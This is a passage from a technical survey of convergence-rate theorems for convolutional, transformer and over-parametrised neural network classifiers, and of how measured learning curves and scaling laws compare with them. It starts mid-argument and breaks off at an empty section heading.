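where L₁ is the order of the number of convolutional layers, and L₂ is the number of later layers that turn an estimate of η into log odds. The first term is the estimation error. It comes from a Hoeffding-type bound, so it can never fall faster than n^(-1/2), and Zhang and colleagues attribute the slow rate to it.

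The last term causes a further loss that they do not discuss. The later layers approximate the log odds with evenly spaced straight pieces, and the number of pieces grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Balancing L₂/√n against 1/L₂ gives L₂ = n^(1/4) and an error of n^(-1/4), however smooth η is. Converting logistic risk into misclassification error then requires taking a square root, which gives a rate of n^(-1/8).

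Replacing the Hoeffding-type bound with a variance-based one removes much of the loss. Zhang and colleagues did this for fully connected networks, and the table includes their bound among the exponents for this model without a noise condition.

| Network and training loss | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, logistic | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Fully connected, logistic | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
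| Convolutional, squared | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Best possible | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The third row shows that neither the model nor the convolutional architecture causes the gap in the second row. The rest of that gap comes from the conversion between losses, and the true error of logistic training may well fall faster.

Kohler and Langer also prove a rate with twice the exponent when labels are nearly certain. At a million examples, their condition requires η to be within about 0.001 of 0 or 1 for 99.9% of images. The condition tightens as n grows, so a fixed distribution can keep meeting it only if its labels are noise-free, as with the similar condition of Kim and colleagues. For noise-free labels, fully connected networks have a proven rate of order 1/n up to logarithms, which is far better than Kohler and Langer's n^(-1/4).

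### Convolutional networks for any smooth η

Convolutional networks can also reach the optimal rate without an image model. Yang, Feng and Zhou (2024), in *On the rates of convergence for learning with convolutional neural networks*, consider filters that slide along a list of d numbers. If η has smoothness β below (d+3)/2 and the noise exponent is q, their network with the lowest hinge loss has an excess hinge risk, and so an excess risk, of at most order

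(log²n / n)^(β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+d)).

This matches the minimax exponent for every q. Six channels are enough, and only the depth grows with the sample size n, like (n/log²n)^(d/(β(q+2)+d)). Unlike the sparse networks of Kim and colleagues, these networks have a fixed pattern of connections. For d = 10, β = 2 and q = 1, the network needs about 5,600 layers for a million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With filters of length 3, that is about 640,000 weights.

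Such depth would normally increase the covering number. Yang and colleagues prevent this by limiting the product of the layers' weight norms to a power of n. The logarithm of the covering number then grows like L·log n instead of L². In the example, the same argument with L² would give an exponent of 0.15 instead of 0.25.

However, the construction makes the convolutional network imitate a fully connected network with one hidden layer, so it does not use the advantages of convolution. Each hidden unit takes several layers to imitate, for example 392 layers with filters of length 3 and 784 inputs. The exponent still depends on d, which makes the rate useless for images. Kohler and colleagues had already objected to proofs by imitation because such proofs cannot identify problems on which convolutional networks do better than fully connected ones.

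The constants also matter. Shen and colleagues cover networks that mix convolutional and fully connected layers in any order. Under the exponential loss, their constant grows exponentially with d, which they attribute to the steepness of that loss. The slopes of the hinge and logistic losses never exceed 1 in magnitude, while the exponential loss has a slope of about 22,000 in magnitude at an output of -10 for a label of +1. Even the polynomial constants for the hinge and logistic losses can greatly increase the amount of data needed. If one grew like d², then at a rate of n^(-1/4) a colour image with 3,072 inputs would need about 8·10^27 times as much data as a problem with one input.

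Shen and colleagues also show that these networks avoid the curse of dimensionality if the inputs lie on or near a low-dimensional surface.

Many practical networks are residual, meaning each block of layers adds its output to its input. According to Yang and colleagues, Oono and Suzuki proved that residual convolutional networks achieve the optimal regression rate. Their proof needs either blocks whose depth grows with n or a suitable mask on the weights. As with fully connected networks, the regression result gives the optimal classification exponent for q = 0.

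### Classifiers based on a transformer encoder

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a vector. In every layer, several attention heads move information between tokens. A head uses three matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. The inner product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, which determines how much of the second token's value the head adds to the first. A small ReLU network then processes each token separately.

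Gurevych, Kohler and Şahin (2021), in *On the rate of convergence of a classifier*, assume that η is a composition of functions with smoothness β, each depending on at most d* numbers. Their encoder minimises the squared loss under a limit on the number of nonzero weights, and its excess risk is at most a constant times

log³n · n^(-β/(2β+d*)).

If the stages have different β and d*, the slowest one determines the rate. The table compares the recommended size for β = 2, d* = 4 and texts of 128 tokens with 768 numbers each with the size of BERT-base, the pretrained model from the experiments.

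| | Growth with n | At a million examples | BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads per layer | n^0.5 | 1,000 | 12 |
| Numbers per token | n^0.5 · log n | about 12 million | 768 |
| Attention layers | fixed | not specified | 12 |
| Nonzero weights | n^0.5 · log²n | about 1.5 million | not limited |

The theoretical encoder is therefore extremely wide, and almost all its weights are zero. If the constant is 1, the bound is about 83 at a million examples and falls below 1/2 only at about 4·10^21 examples.

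The theorem as stated also allows β below 1, where its rate cannot hold in general. For example, two stages with β = 1/2 can produce a function η with smoothness 1/4. For d* = 1, the best possible exponent is then 0.17, but the theorem gives 0.25. The problem does not arise if β is at least 1 at every stage.

The theorem also uses an unusual form of attention. A practical head averages over all tokens, with weights that depend on the scores. Here, each token receives only the value of the highest-scoring token, multiplied by the score. Because the score is a product, a head can multiply two stored numbers exactly, which a ReLU network can only approximate. The theorem also stores each token's position in separate coordinates, whereas the original transformer (Vaswani et al., 2017) adds sine and cosine values to the token's vector. Gurevych and colleagues leave open whether their result holds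 with that encoding.

The assumption allows the functions to combine any numbers from any tokens, so it is not specific to language. Fully connected networks achieve the same exponent for such an η. The theorem shows that transformers can match fully connected networks, but gives no reason to expect transformers to do better.

The paper's experiments cannot fill that gap because they rely on pretraining, which the theory leaves out. BERT, which had been pretrained on 3.3 billion words of other text, made errors on 2.9% of restaurant and business reviews when classifying them as positive or negative. The error rate was 5.0% for a convolutional network that read individual characters and 4.6% for a method based on counts of short phrases.

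Later work relaxes some of these simplifications. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized Transformer classifier* (Kohler and Krzyżak, 2023) proves an upper bound when gradient descent learns all the weights. *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* (2025) studies transformers that estimate class probabilities from labelled examples in their input. It bounds a capped divergence like that of Bos and Schmidt-Hieber, and the bound includes a term for imperfect optimisation.

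Two papers from 2026 are relevant to classification but do not settle its rate. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with C^(s,λ) Targets* concerns regression, but if its assumptions allow labels of 0 and 1, the square root of its regression rate is the optimal classification rate for q = 0. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* uses a complexity measure that typically gives rates of order 1/n without an assumption on the variance. For a growing network, one must still balance such a bound against the approximation error.

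### Which of these rates are optimal?

Several of the papers prove only upper bounds. Minimax lower bounds apply to every architecture, so we can compare their exponents with those of the upper bounds for the same class of distributions.

| Classifier | Assumption on η | Exponent | Matches a lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, hinge loss | smooth in all d inputs | β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+d) | yes, for every q |
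| Convolutional, squared loss | max-pooling model, one object | β/(2β+4) | yes, for q = 0 |
| Convolutional, logistic loss | max-pooling model | min(β/(4β+8), 1/8) | no |
| Transformer encoder, squared loss | composition, β at least 1 | β/(2β+d*) | yes, for q = 0 |

For larger q, the two squared-loss results do not achieve the best possible rate. Their proofs bound the squared error in η, and converting that bound in the usual way gives an exponent of 0.33 for β = 2, d* = 4 and q = 1, while the best possible is 0.40. The hinge-loss argument of Yang and colleagues might close this gap for the max-pooling model if it can be combined with the approximation results of Kohler and colleagues.

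## Do the guarantees hold for over-parametrised networks trained by gradient descent?

Most of the rates so far are for the network with the lowest training loss in a class of limited size, often with few nonzero weights. Practitioners usually train dense networks with more weights than examples, starting from random weights and running gradient descent for a limited time. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2022) notes that the classical results do not account for over-parametrisation or the training method.

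### Hard to optimise, easy to fit

Finding the classifier with the fewest training errors is NP-hard even for a single linear unit, so no polynomial-time algorithm can always do it unless P = NP.

Fitting the training data becomes easy when the network is wide enough. A network with one hidden layer of n units can fit any labels on n distinct inputs, because the inputs have distinct projections onto some line and the network can bend at each projection. *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* (2018) proves that gradient descent can also find a nearly perfect fit under the squared loss when the width is a large enough power of n and no two inputs are too close together. The number of steps needed to reach a training loss of ε grows only like log(1/ε).

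Over-parametrisation therefore removes the optimisation problem, but it also removes the size limit that kept the estimation error small.

### Consistency is weaker than a rate

A learning method is consistent for a distribution if its excess risk tends to zero as n grows, and universally consistent if this happens for every distribution. Consistency does not specify how fast the excess risk falls. For example, an excess risk of 1/log(log n) tends to zero but is still 0.38 at a million examples. Since no rate holds for all distributions, universal consistency is the strongest guarantee a method can have without assumptions about the distribution.

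Ko and Huo (2024) state in *Universal Consistency of Wide and Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with the lowest logistic loss on the sample are universally consistent if their width or depth is at least the sample size n. The number of nonzero weights can grow in proportion to n, and the limit on weight size also grows. These networks fit every training label, including the noisy ones.

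The proof first shows that the minimiser makes no training errors, because some network in the class has a loss of at most (log 2)/n on every example, whereas any misclassified example has a loss of at least log 2. It then covers the set of networks with excess risk of at least ε by finitely many neighbourhoods and applies the law of large numbers to each. With enough data, therefore, none of these networks can match the training accuracy of a nearly optimal one.

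That conclusion is false when labels are noisy. Suppose η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, so that the Bayes classifier always predicts +1 and errs on about 10% of the sample. A large enough network can predict -1 everywhere except in narrow spikes around the examples labelled +1. It makes no training errors, but its true error is 90%. Such a network exists for every sample, so at every sample size, some bad networks match the training accuracy of good ones. The proof's mistake is to treat the set of all continuous functions bounded by 1 as compact.

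Ko and Huo also remark that the result holds for any continuous loss whose minimiser makes no training errors. The hinge loss is a counterexample, because the spiky network has zero hinge loss, so it is a minimiser if the class contains it. Training with the logistic loss might still not produce such networks, but this proof does not establish that.

Their theorem on minimax rates concerns the network with the fewest training errors. It covers any class of functions η that networks can approximate as efficiently as the best possible code. If describing a function to within ε takes about ε^(-1/a) bits and the minimax rate is n^(-m), the network has about n^w nonzero weights, where

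w = (q+2)m / (2(q+1)a), and the theorem requires w ≤ 1 - m.

The network therefore has fewer nonzero weights than there are examples, which makes this a classical result about small networks. For Besov functions, a class that allows some irregularity, the usual estimation bound supports the stated rate when q = 0 but not when q is larger. For example, with one input, β = 2 and q = 1/2, the theorem gives a rate of n^(-0.60), but the estimation error in the earlier formula falls only like n^(-0.45). Ko and Huo also presented logistic-loss minimisers as candidates for minimax rates in an earlier version, but not in the published one.

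### When fitting noisy labels does no harm

With a single input variable, fitting every label can prevent a classifier's excess risk from converging to zero. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) prove this in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* for classifiers that fit all the labels and do not change their prediction between neighbouring examples with the same label. If η = 0.9 everywhere, about 1% of inputs lie between two neighbouring examples that are both labelled -1. The classifier predicts -1 for these inputs, so its probability of error there is 0.9 instead of the optimal 0.1. Its excess risk is therefore at least about 0.008, however large n becomes.

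A classifier can avoid this by changing its prediction back between the two examples. One that does so is the singular kernel classifier, which predicts the sign of

sum over training examples of y_i / |x - x_i|^d.

The weight of an example becomes infinite as x approaches it, so the classifier fits every label. But about n·r^d examples lie within distance r of x, each with a weight of at least r^(-d), so each doubling of the distance adds roughly the same total weight. The nearest example is about n^(-1/d) away, so the distance doubles about (log₂n)/d times before it reaches 1. As n grows, the nearest examples therefore make up a smaller share of the total weight, and other examples still close to x outweigh a noisy neighbour.

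Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022), in *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, prove that some infinitely wide and deep networks implement consistent classifiers of this type. The activation function determines whether such a network becomes a singular kernel classifier, copies the label of the nearest training example, or always predicts the most common label. When η = 0.9, copying the nearest label gives an error of 18%, compared with 10% for the Bayes classifier. The activations that give consistency, which Ko and Huo describe as polynomial and sinusoidal, differ from ReLU and the sigmoid. "Optimality" in the paper's title means consistency, and the 2023 journal version uses that word in its title.

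A classifier that is consistent in this sense can converge very slowly. With a million examples, there are about ten doublings of distance when d = 2 but only two when d = 10, so a noisy neighbour still strongly influences the prediction.

High dimension can help in a different way, because it provides directions in which a classifier can memorise a wrong label with little effect on other inputs. Suppose two classes are centred at μ and -μ, where μ has length 10, and every input has standard normal noise in each of a million coordinates. There are 1,000 examples, and each label has a 10% chance of being flipped. Take the linear classifier with weights

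w = y_1·x_1 + … + y_n·x_n,

which is the direction of the first gradient descent step from zero.

For a training example, y_i·(w·x_i) contains the term |x_i|², which is about 1,000,000. If the example's label is flipped, the other examples lower the result by about 80,000, with a random error of about 32,000. The result stays positive, so the classifier fits all 1,000 labels. For a new input, the training examples contribute about 80,000 in the right direction, with a random error of about 33,000, so the classifier chooses the wrong centre about 0.7% of the time. Its excess risk is about 0.006.

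This kind of benign overfitting requires d to be much larger than n·|μ|² and much smaller than n·|μ|⁴. If d and μ stay fixed, the first condition fails as n grows, so the dimension must grow with the sample. Ko and Huo cite Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), who proved exponentially fast convergence for two-layer networks trained by gradient descent on data of roughly this type.

### Stopping early

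Stopping gradient descent early can greatly reduce the amount of data needed, even when a perfect fit would do no harm with enough data. *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (Buna, Liu and Rebeschini, 2026) studies linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes with flipped labels and noise concentrated in relatively few directions. If the i-th largest noise variance falls like i^(-2a), with a above 1/2, gradient descent on the logistic loss reaches the minimax rate n^(-2a/(2a+1)) when stopped at the right time. If the variances fall exponentially, the rate is (log n)/n.

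By contrast, when d is about n·log n, every linear classifier that fits all the labels has an excess risk of at least order 1/log n. With a = 1 and constants set to 1, reaching an excess risk of 0.05 takes about 90 examples with early stopping and about 485 million with a perfect fit. There are far fewer directions for memorising labels harmlessly than in the million-dimensional example.

In a simulation with 972 examples, 3,888 inputs and 10% of labels flipped, the excess risk first fell and then rose as training approached a perfect fit. Buna and colleagues also avoid the square root that usually appears when converting a bound on logistic risk into a bound on misclassification. Their proof covers only linear classifiers in this model, but it supports the suspicion that the square root in the earlier logistic rates comes from the method of proof.

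In theory, training stops when the weight vector becomes four times as long as the ideal one, but the ideal vector is unknown in practice. A practitioner would have to use held-out data to decide when to stop, and the theorem does not cover that.

### Small weights in place of a small network

Early stopping works because it limits how far the weights can move. To see why distance can replace size, consider a linear model with weights v of length at most R and input features φ_i of length at most 1. Its Rademacher complexity measures how well it can match random signs s_i, each +1 or -1:

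average of the maximum over v of (1/n)·sum of s_i·(v·φ_i) ≤ R/√n.

The best v points in the direction of the sum of s_i·φ_i, whose typical length is at most √n. The complexity is therefore at most R/√n, regardless of the number of weights. With R = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is 0.1.

A wide network behaves almost like such a model while its weights stay close to their starting values. The features are the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights, and their inner products define the neural tangent kernel. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of this linear approximation by order L^(8/3)·R^(4/3)/N^(1/6), up to logarithms, for a network of depth L and width N. Halving this bound takes about 64 times the width, which helps explain why the theorems require such wide networks.

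Averaging can also control complexity. The transformer classifier of Kohler and Krzyżak combines a huge number of small transformers, with nonnegative output weights that add up to at most 1. An average cannot match random signs better than its best member, so adding transformers does not increase the Rademacher complexity.

Ji and colleagues prove consistency for any distribution with bounded inputs, including noisy ones, by limiting how far the weights move from initialisation. They train the first layer of a shallow ReLU network on the logistic loss and, among the steps whose weights are within a chosen distance of initialisation, keep the one with the lowest training loss. To reach an excess logistic risk of order ε, they use at least 1/ε² examples, 1/(8ε) steps and a width of 1/ε^8. If the right distance is unknown, the width rises to 1/ε^(40/3), and the small number of steps keeps the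 weights close to initialisation.

For ε = 0.01 and constants set to 1, this means 10,000 examples, about 13 steps and a width of 10^16, or about 5·10^26 if the distance is unknown. Even then, the excess misclassification risk is only guaranteed to be at most 0.14. These figures treat the complexity of the target as fixed. For a general distribution, that complexity can grow without limit as ε shrinks, so the theorem gives consistency but no universal rate.

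### Rates for gradient descent itself

*On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler, 2025) proves a nearly optimal regression rate when gradient descent trains all the weights. The network is a weighted sum of K small networks with the activation 1/(1 + e^(-x)). The output weights start at zero and the inner weights at random values. The range of the first-layer weights grows like n^(1/(2β+d))·log n, so that some of the small networks can represent fine detail.

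The proof compares gradient descent with any fixed set of weights v near the starting weights w_0. With step size λ and t steps, the lowest training loss along the way is at most

loss at v + |v - w_0|²/(2λt) + λD²/2 + linearisation error,

where D limits the length of the gradient. Small steps keep the third term small, and enough of them make the second term small. This leaves the question of whether a good network v exists near the random start. Kohler makes this very likely by using so many small networks that some of them begin close to the required building blocks. Meanwhile the weights stay bounded, which limits the covering number even though the network is over-parametrised.

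Kohler's regression result, like the earlier ones, gives a classification rate. Kohler, Krzyżak and Walter (2024), in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized convolutional neural network*, use a similar argument for images. They assume that η is the average of one function, with smoothness between 1/2 and 1, over all patches of s by s pixels, and they add a penalty on the output weights. In the table, δ can be any positive number, c is a constant, and ν is the margin in the theorem of Li and colleagues. The table omits logarithmic factors from their width and guarantee.

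| Result | Starting weights | Size | Training | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohler | output 0, inner uniform | K networks, K a very high power of n | step c/(nK³), order K³/log n steps | excess risk n^(-β/(2β+d)+δ) |
| Kohler and colleagues | output 0, inner uniform | K above n^(2s²+7) | step 1/M, order M·log n steps, with M at least K^(3/2) times a power of log n | excess risk n^(-1/(2s²+2)+δ) |
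| Li and colleagues | inner Gaussian, output fixed at ±1 | width n³L^16·d/ν^8 | step at most 4/(5L), order n/step steps | logistic risk L^6/(nν²) |
| Ji and colleagues | inner Gaussian, output fixed at ±1 | width ε^(-8) to ε^(-40/3) | step 4·width^(1/4), 1/(8ε) steps | consistency |

Kohler's rate has the best possible exponent for q = 0, apart from δ, but it requires K to grow faster than n^2,482,934 when d = 10 and β = 2. For a million examples, this power of n has about 14.9 million digits. The number of training steps grows like the cube of K.

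The same rate holds if gradient descent trains only the output weights and leaves the inner weights at their random starting values. *Learning of deep convolutional network image classifiers via stochastic gradient descent* (2024) makes the same observation about several earlier results. These theorems therefore do not explain what networks gain by learning their inner layers. Kohler also leaves open whether the result extends to compositions of simple functions. This is a serious gap because composition was one of the main explanations for how networks avoid the curse of dimensionality.

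The convergence rate in the convolutional result does not depend on the number of pixels. But for 2 by 2 patches its exponent is 0.10, compared with the 0.17 possible for a function of four variables with smoothness 1. The network also needs more than n^15 parallel parts for n training examples, which is more than 10^90 for a million examples.

Li and colleagues obtain a much faster rate by assuming that the starting network's derivatives already separate the training examples by a margin ν. With noisy labels, this margin would shrink as n grows, because very similar inputs would eventually have opposite labels. The result is therefore mainly about noise-free problems, for which exact minimisers also have a rate of order 1/n up to logarithms. With L = 3, ν = 0.1, d = 10 and constants and logarithms set to 1, the bound falls to 1/2 at about 146,000 examples, which requires a width of about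 10^32. The paper's table comparing the result with earlier work lists the width as only L^16/ν^8, which is enough for the training error but omits the factor n³d needed for the risk bound.

The experiment used a width of only 128. The label depended on two of the d inputs, and the test error was close to 0.15·d²/n, consistent with the predicted d²/n rate. But for d = 6 there are only 64 possible inputs, and a training sample of 64 random draws includes about 63% of them. The test covered all 64, including those seen in training, so much of the measured accuracy could come from memorisation.

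Newer regression results need less extreme networks. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves minimax rates, up to logarithmic factors, for ordinary fully connected networks with smooth activations. The width has to grow only polynomially with n, and the result also covers stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from part of the sample. The paper's assumptions describe how well the target fits the neural tangent kernel. Kohler objects to earlier assumptions of this kind because it is hard to tell which ordinary smooth functions satisfy them.

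### Flat minima can still overfit

The step size may also limit overfitting. Gradient descent overshoots a minimum that is too sharp, so it can settle only where the largest curvature of the training loss is at most 2 divided by the step size. Earlier work showed that such flat solutions cannot overfit noisy data for two-layer ReLU networks with one input and the squared loss.

The logistic loss is different. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take n evenly spaced inputs with any labels and construct a network whose output is z or -z at every example, always with the correct sign. The largest curvature is at most of order

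(n²z + 1)·e^(-z).

With n = 100, z = 20 and a constant of 1, this is about 0.0004, even if every label is random. The logistic loss is almost flat wherever the network is confident, so making the outputs larger flattens the minimum without correcting any classification errors.

Flatness does help where the network's predicted probabilities are not close to 0 or 1. Suppose its outputs stay bounded and the length of its weight vector grows like n^0.9. Without flatness, the bound on the gap between training and expected logistic loss falls only like n^(-0.04). With flatness, Qiao and Wang prove that the excess logistic risk falls like n^(-0.4) in the interior of the region where the true log odds are moderate. This is the best possible rate when the slope of the log odds has bounded total variation, and it holds at any width. The risk here is for new labels at the training inputs, and taking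 the usual square root gives a rate of n^(-0.2) for the excess misclassification risk.

The result also requires the network to fit the examples in that region at least as well as the true log odds do. Qiao and Wang do not prove that gradient descent finds such a network. In their simulations, with 400 hidden units and up to 400 examples, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to the overfitted solutions, especially in the larger samples.

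## Do measured learning curves follow the theory?

Most of the theorems bound the excess risk by a power of n. If an error equals c·n^(-a), its logarithm is log c - a·log n, so plotting the error against n on logarithmic axes gives a straight line with slope -a. Researchers therefore estimate a by training networks on samples of several sizes, plotting the error on new examples this way, and fitting a line. The plot is called a learning curve, and people who work on large models usually call the fitted formula a scaling law.

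### The floor under the curve

Test error includes the error of the Bayes classifier, which is unknown for real data. This constant makes the learning curve deviate from a straight line on a log-log plot, even when the excess risk follows a power law. For example, if the test error is 0.05 + 2·n^(-1/2), the excess risk has exponent 0.5, but the measured exponent depends on the estimate of the Bayes error we subtract before taking logarithms.

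| Floor subtracted | 100 to 1,000 examples | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 0.05 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.055 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 1.05 |

Overestimating the floor by 0.005 doubles the last exponent. If we don't subtract a floor at all, the measured exponent is the true exponent a multiplied by the share of the error above the floor. Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) apply this relation to language models in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*. With a true exponent of 1/3 and a floor of 5% of the loss at n = 1, their formula gives an apparent exponent of about 0.05 at n = 10^6.

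Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, report that leaving out the floor can easily cut a fitted exponent by more than half. Fitting the floor together with the exponent helps, but the result can be unstable. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), fits to independent samples of 128 training runs each agree near the data but give very different estimates of the floor. Simulations such as the cosine-boundary experiment avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the Bayes error.

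### Measurements on images, speech and text

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves in four fields, using about 50 years of GPU time. They shuffled each training set, divided it into subsets that were each roughly twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude, and searched for the best network size for each subset. They did not subtract an error floor from the resulting curves.

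| Task and measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the measure |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, error rate | 0.31 | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition, character error | 0.30 | 10 times as much |
| German-English translation, error per token | 0.13 | 225 times as much |
| Predicting the next character, cross-entropy | 0.09 | 1,600 times as much |
| Predicting the next word, cross-entropy | 0.07 | 39,000 times as much |

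Changing the architecture usually moved the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. For example, two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent on word prediction. This fits the idea that the exponent depends mainly on the problem.

The ImageNet line covers a short range because, although the samples had between 1 and 800 images for each of 1,000 classes, the networks did little better than guessing below about 25 images per class. The exponent also depends on how errors are counted, rising from 0.31 to 0.49 when the true label only had to be among the network's five most probable labels. A lower error floor for this easier task could explain part of the difference.

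Hestness and colleagues considered their exponents unexplained because the theory they surveyed gave 1/2 or 1. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning Curve Theory* that those values are typical of finite-dimensional models, and constructs a toy model that can produce any positive exponent. Different parameters can also give the same exponent in the rates for smooth η. With β = 2, the two-class formula β(q+1)/(β(q+2)+d*) gives 0.31 for d* = 2.5 and q = 0, for d* = 6.9 and q = 1, or for d* = 47 and q = 10. Testing the theory therefore requires measuring the smoothness, noise or dimension separately, as well as the slope.

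More recent image measurements are hard to compare with these. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) gives an exponent of 0.03 for networks pretrained on 5,000 to one million satellite images, after excluding runs that got stuck. If the exponent applies to the loss itself, 200 times as much data lowers the loss by only about 15%. But this is the loss on the pretraining task, not on classification, and much of the slow decline could be due to a minimum below which the loss cannot fall.

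### Language models as classifiers

A language model that predicts the next token is a classifier whose input is the preceding text and whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which cannot fall below the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal predictor. The theorems assume independent draws, but nearby examples in a text overlap.

In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) trained models with 125 million weights on three collections of text and code. They also quote exponents for GPT-2-type models and for Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind in 2022.

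| Measurement | Floor | Exponent in n |
|---|---|---|
| Word models (Hestness and colleagues) | none | 0.07 |
| GPT-2-type models | none | 0.095 |
| Three collections (Havrilla and Liao) | none | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| Chinchilla | fitted | 0.28 |
| Two-layer transformers (Barkeshli and colleagues) | fitted for each network size | about 0.5 |

The texts and networks also differ, so the floor may not explain the whole spread. The last row measures something different, because when the network size is fixed, the fitted floor includes the approximation error and the exponent describes only the estimation error. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) argue in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that the estimation error falls like 1/n once n is far larger than the number of weights, and they confirmed this on several image datasets with networks of about a thousand weights. The convergence theorems give exponents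 for networks that grow with n, so the composite curves of Hestness and colleagues are closer to what the theorems describe.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the slope from the text itself. Suppose the correlation between tokens m places apart falls like m^(-v). A sample of n tokens measures correlations with a random error of about n^(-1/2), so it reveals them only up to a distance of about n^(1/(2v)). If the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit like m^(-u) as the context grows to m tokens, the excess loss falls like

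n^(-u/(2v)).

For TinyStories, a collection of short machine-written stories, u = 0.325 and v = 0.88, which gives a prediction of 0.185. For WikiText, taken from Wikipedia, the prediction is 0.141. The learning curves of small transformers agreed with both predictions, within their error ranges, over most of the sample sizes tested.

This is probably the most direct prediction of a measured slope so far, because no constant was adjusted to fit the learning curves. It assumes that the network quickly learns to use whatever context the sample reveals, and the tests reached contexts of only a few tens of tokens. The rescaled curves also treat the limiting uncertainty as zero, which is doubtful for real text. A nonzero limit would flatten both the predicted and the measured curves, so their slopes could agree and both be too low.

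Barkeshli and colleagues show that learning curves can follow a power law even when the data contain none. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a random graph with about 8,000 nodes. Neither the graph nor the walks contain power laws, but the excess loss still fell like n^(-0.75) on average. Counting how often each step occurs would have given the faster rate of 1/n.

### Predicting the slope from the dimension of the data

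If inputs lie near a surface of low dimension d*, that dimension should determine the slope. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, tested this for the slope of the loss against the number of weights, S. They divide the surface into about S pieces, each about S^(-1/d*) wide. As in Yarotsky's construction for β = 2, the error on each piece is about the square of its width, so the squared loss falls like S^(-4/d*).

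To estimate d*, they recorded the outputs of the last hidden layer and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a d*-dimensional surface, the second distance is more than t times the first with probability t^(-d*). The second distance is therefore more than double the first for a quarter of the points when d* = 2, but for only about one point in a thousand when d* = 10.

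The prediction worked well when a random "teacher" network with 2 to 19 inputs generated the data. When the teacher was a sum of functions of separate groups of inputs, the largest group determined the slope, as the theory of compositions suggests. Small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 also fitted the prediction, though the lines for MNIST and SVHN were less clear.

The predicted equality did not hold for GPT-2. An exponent of 0.076 in the number of weights implies 53 dimensions, but the estimated dimension was above 90. Sharma and Kaplan point out that their theory gives only a lower bound on the exponent, which 0.076 satisfies. The gap is wider if the fit allows for a floor on the loss, because Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 implies only about 12 dimensions. The dimension estimator is also unreliable above about 20 dimensions, and it gave about 7 for the tokens of a single passage.

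Bahri and colleagues extended the argument to the sample size. The nearest training example is about n^(-1/d*) away from a test point, which suggests a loss of n^(-4/d*), although their theorem proves only n^(-1/d*). They confirmed the faster rate using noiseless labels from teacher networks with 2 to 9 inputs. With noise, the regression rate for β = 2 is n^(-4/(4+d*)), so for four inputs the exponent would be 0.5 instead of 1. On real images, they call the relationship "less clear".

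They also found that merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader ones left the slope unchanged, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it considerably. They infer that networks may mostly be learning the surface on which the images lie. But the probability of a merged class is the sum of the probabilities of the original classes in it, and a sum is at least as smooth as its roughest part. A theory based on the structure of η could therefore also fit the unchanged slope.

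Havrilla and Liao applied the idea to language models. Their theorem for transformers bounds the squared error by n^(-2β/(2β+d*)) for β up to 1, and they set β = 1. They estimated d* from distances between the final-layer vectors of tokens, using 20 neighbours per token. The predicted exponents for sample size were within 0.02 of the measured ones on web text, SQL code and TinyStories, but the predicted exponents for the number of weights were too low.

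The agreement in n is less impressive than it looks, because all three measured exponents lie between 0.10 and 0.15, and guessing 0.125 every time would be off by less than 0.025. For web text, doubling the length of the token vectors raised the estimated dimension from 15.6 to 18.7, which lowers the predicted exponent from 0.114 to 0.097. Sharma and Kaplan's estimate of over 90 dimensions, for a similar model and similar text, would give about 0.02. With the dimension at 15.6 but β = 2, the formula would give 0.20. The measured exponents also differ between studies, since Havrilla and Liao's exponent for TinyStories is below 0.15 while Cagnetta and colleagues' curves fit 0.185.

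A dimension estimate can also be meaningless. *Symmetry without a manifold* (2026) shows that, for networks trained on modular addition, estimators return a plausible number even where no dimension exists. It recommends checking whether the estimate changes with the scale of measurement. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) provides a cleaner test because it uses particle-interaction data whose dimension follows from the number of degrees of freedom. It reports that the predicted lower bound on the exponent holds in practice.

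### How fast the best network grows

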